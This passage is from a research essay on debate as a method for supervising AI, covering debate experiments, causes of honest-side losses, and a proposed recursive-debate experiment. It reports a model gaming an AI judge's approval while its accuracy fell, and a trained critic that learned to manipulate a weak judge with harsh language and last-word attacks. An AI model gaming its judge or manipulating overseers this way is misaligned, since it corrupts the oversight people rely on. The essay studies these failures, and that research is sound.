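Later experiments had no recursion, and the judge read the whole debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. Both debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The side with the correct answer won 84% of 154 debates.

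In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions from the same collection but used the language model GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters. Each debate lasted three rounds, and a second program chose the most persuasive of 16 draft arguments for each turn. The honest side won 88% of the time when humans judged and 76% when GPT-4-Turbo judged.

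One side in these debates always has the correct answer. If that side wins a share W of the debates, the liar wins 1 − W, so the honest advantage is 2W − 1. This advantage is 0.68 for the human debaters and 0.76 for GPT-4-Turbo with human judges. Both figures reflect the judges' mistakes as well as the debaters'.

Both teams went through the debates in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes. A debate could have several.

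| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent's points | 21% | 26% |
| Opponent exposed a false statement by the honest side | 8% | no such category |
| Judge overlooked or misread something | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a wrong intuition | 29% | 5% |

The percentages for the human debaters are consistent with 24 lost debates. The honest side's false statements therefore contributed to two losses in 154 debates, and its poor use of evidence contributed to eleven. In both studies, the honest side lost about 7 or 8% of all its debates at least partly because it chose its evidence badly. Khan and colleagues often found a passage in the story that would have settled the question, but the honest debater had overlooked it or repeated an earlier quotation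 instead.

The theory of recursive debate barely covers mistakes like choosing a quotation badly. Such a quotation is true but fails to persuade anyone, whereas a wrong answer to a subclaim is false and an opponent can attack it.

We also can't tell from these counts how much a mistake raises the chance of losing, because they leave out the debates that the honest side won. Suppose the human debaters used evidence poorly in 10% of their 130 wins. Then they lost 46% of the debates in which they made this mistake and 10% of the others, so the mistake made losing much more likely. If they instead used evidence poorly in 40% of their wins, they lost 17% of the debates with the mistake and 14% of those without it, so the mistake made little difference.

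False statements were rare, but judges usually ruled strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. They did this even though Michael and colleagues, knowing that honest debaters also make mistakes, had left out the original instruction to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible. These rulings were sometimes wrong, for instance when an honest debater had misread the story or when a liar persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. In at least one debate, the person defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

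When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human judgments on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't say whether this corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters'. The difference matters for recursive debate because adding judges doesn't keep a prover from losing once it has made a false claim at the leaf.

### Whether stronger debaters help the honest side

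Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. The honest side's win rate was 78%, compared with 84% with human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. This fits the idea that skill helps the honest side more than the liar, but the difference in win rates could be due to chance.

Khan and colleagues provide better evidence from a tournament between 20 versions of four language models. They gave each version two persuasiveness ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Every model scored higher with correct answers, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters.

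*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' skill when they could read a text that the judge couldn't see. There was no clear trend on questions where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

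The liars in these studies may have been unusually weak. Developers had already trained the models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer would often concede. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest that their human liars may have missed winning strategies. An honest debater is less likely to lose through its own mistakes against weak opponents, so the measured advantage could shrink as liars improve.

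Extra rounds made little difference to strong judges in either of the two language-model studies. This doesn't show how depth affects a recursive debate, because a round in these experiments adds more discussion of the original question, while a recursive round moves to a smaller question.

Experiments that assign the correct answer to one side also miss the most basic honest mistake, which is to start on the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues looked at debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. So an honest debater would have started on the wrong side in 12% to 29% of these debates, depending on the type of question. The judge caught many more of these errors than when a single adviser argued for its own wrong answer unopposed.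 But the opponent who corrected the error was arguing for an answer that the same model would not have chosen.

### What newer models and training runs add

*VeRA* (2026) used debate to check 195 candidate answers to 58 mathematics problems. The results imply that 58 candidates were correct and 137 were wrong. Averaged over three runs, debate accepted 64% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, an honest advantage of 0.62. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 52% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, an advantage of 0.34. However, debate could use up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one.

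Correct answers lost about 36% of the time. According to *VeRA*, some of these solutions were very hard to check, some had mixed evidence that fell short of the threshold for acceptance, and some drew an incorrect mathematical objection from a debater. These objections contributed to the rejection of correct answers, whereas in the theory they do no harm because the judge sees at the leaf that they are wrong.

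Training studies have mostly measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that improvement, after earlier attempts had failed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate in mathematics with training a single model on an AI judge's verdicts. The judge's approval of the single model kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When the model had an opponent, both rose together.

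In that study's single-model version, the judge is instructed to mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, even if the final answer is right. A model can easily do this in good faith, and it is the same kind of mistake as giving a false reason why 91 is not prime. Measuring the accuracy of final answers can't show how often it happens.

A research update of 2 July 2026 describes training runs in which the honest side lost for a different reason. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed solutions to competition problems, another copy criticised them, and a weaker Llama model judged. In the longer version of the debate, the judge began rejecting many more correct proposals after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It would even agree with a proposal at first, then attack it in the final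 statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposals still became more accurate as training went on. Proposers with correct solutions were losing without having made a mistake, but a correct solution presumably still had a better chance than a wrong one, which is the difference training needs. These runs used one dataset and one random seed, so they are only an early sign. A stronger judge gave in to the critic more slowly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) also found that the judge's ability matters, with debate beating a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level.

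Guan and Hou tested a recursive protocol, the prover-estimator game, but their prover never learned to play it. They kept the trees shallow to save computing power, but 120 training steps still took four days for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. A prover with the right answer could have lost on one of the many irrelevant subclaims, but they didn't count how often this happened. They also describe an ordinary recursive debate as a baseline, but they present results only for the prover-estimator game.

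### The missing experiment

The later OpenAI debates and Guan and Hou's test were recursive, but the story debates, the nine-task study and the July training runs were not. Barnes suggested to Filan in 2021 that one might use the rate at which humans make mistakes and the rate at which a dishonest debater finds problems to work out what a set of rules guarantees. An experiment could set the mistake rate for honest provers and measure how often a dishonest debater finds problems.

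Such an experiment would need questions for which a computer can determine whether every subclaim is true. Researchers could invent a body of medical studies, each made up of trials that meet or fail certain criteria, and ask whether a treatment works. They would then alter a few of the records that the honest prover reads, so that it makes false claims without being told to lie. Some alterations should be random and others share a cause, such as a misdefined term. The prover will also make mistakes of its own, so some debates should use unaltered records.

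The same prover would face several opponents. One picks a subclaim at random, one is a copy of the prover with correct records, and one receives a list of the prover's mistakes in the current round. Suppose each claim has nine subclaims, a debate lasts five rounds, and the prover loses whenever the debate reaches one of its mistakes. The prover's chances of winning with a true claim would then be as follows.

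| Error rate | Opponent picks at random | Opponent knows the current mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 1% | 95% | 64% |
| 5% | 77% | 10% |

The copy's results would probably fall between the two columns, and where they fell would show how good a real liar is at finding honest mistakes. At a 1% error rate, this part would need only a few dozen debates against each opponent to tell 95% from 64%. If the prover did better than the prediction in the first column, a mistake would lose the debate less often than it does in the model.

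An experiment that changed only the rule for combining answers would test whether sensitivity determines how often honest debaters lose through their own mistakes. Li and colleagues call requiring every subclaim to be true a classic debate strategy, but they are more interested in fuzzier rules. With nine subclaims, the strict rule has a sensitivity of 9, while a majority rule that also requires the prover to report at least seven true subclaims has a sensitivity of at most 7/3.

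If the draw is random and there are three rounds, an honest prover with a 1% error rate loses at most about 3% of debates from the draw landing on one of its mistakes. A liar is guaranteed to lose only about 0.1% of debates under the strict rule, but about 8% under the majority rule. The honest prover should therefore lose less often than the liar under the majority rule, but may not under the strict one. An experiment would need about 450 debates with each kind of prover to distinguish a 3% loss rate from an 8% one. The true claims should have eight or nine true subclaims, so that one mistake doesn't leave the honest prover with fewer than the required seven.

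The experiment should also compare accidental flaws with deliberate ones, because the optimistic model, in which both sides err, treats them alike. Researchers could run pairs of debates on the same false claim, where the prover believes the claim in one debate and knows it is false in the other. Both debates would use the same challenger, which wouldn't know which kind of prover it faced. If the sincere prover loses much more often, the optimistic model overstates the honest side's chances.

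Every debate, including those the honest side won, needs a full record of that side's mistakes. For each mistake, the record should show whether the opponent disputed it, whether the prover noticed it, and who won. These records would show how many mistakes the honest side made without losing, which is unknown for the story debates.

A computer should judge the leaves at first, so that no honest prover loses because of a judge's error. People could judge a sample later. Guan and Hou recommend a similar order for their own protocol, with leaf verdicts made reliable before any training and hidden flaws tested last. The final stage would freeze the honest prover and train only its opponent. If the prover's win rate on true claims then fell from 95% towards 64%, the opponent would have learned where the prover makes mistakes.
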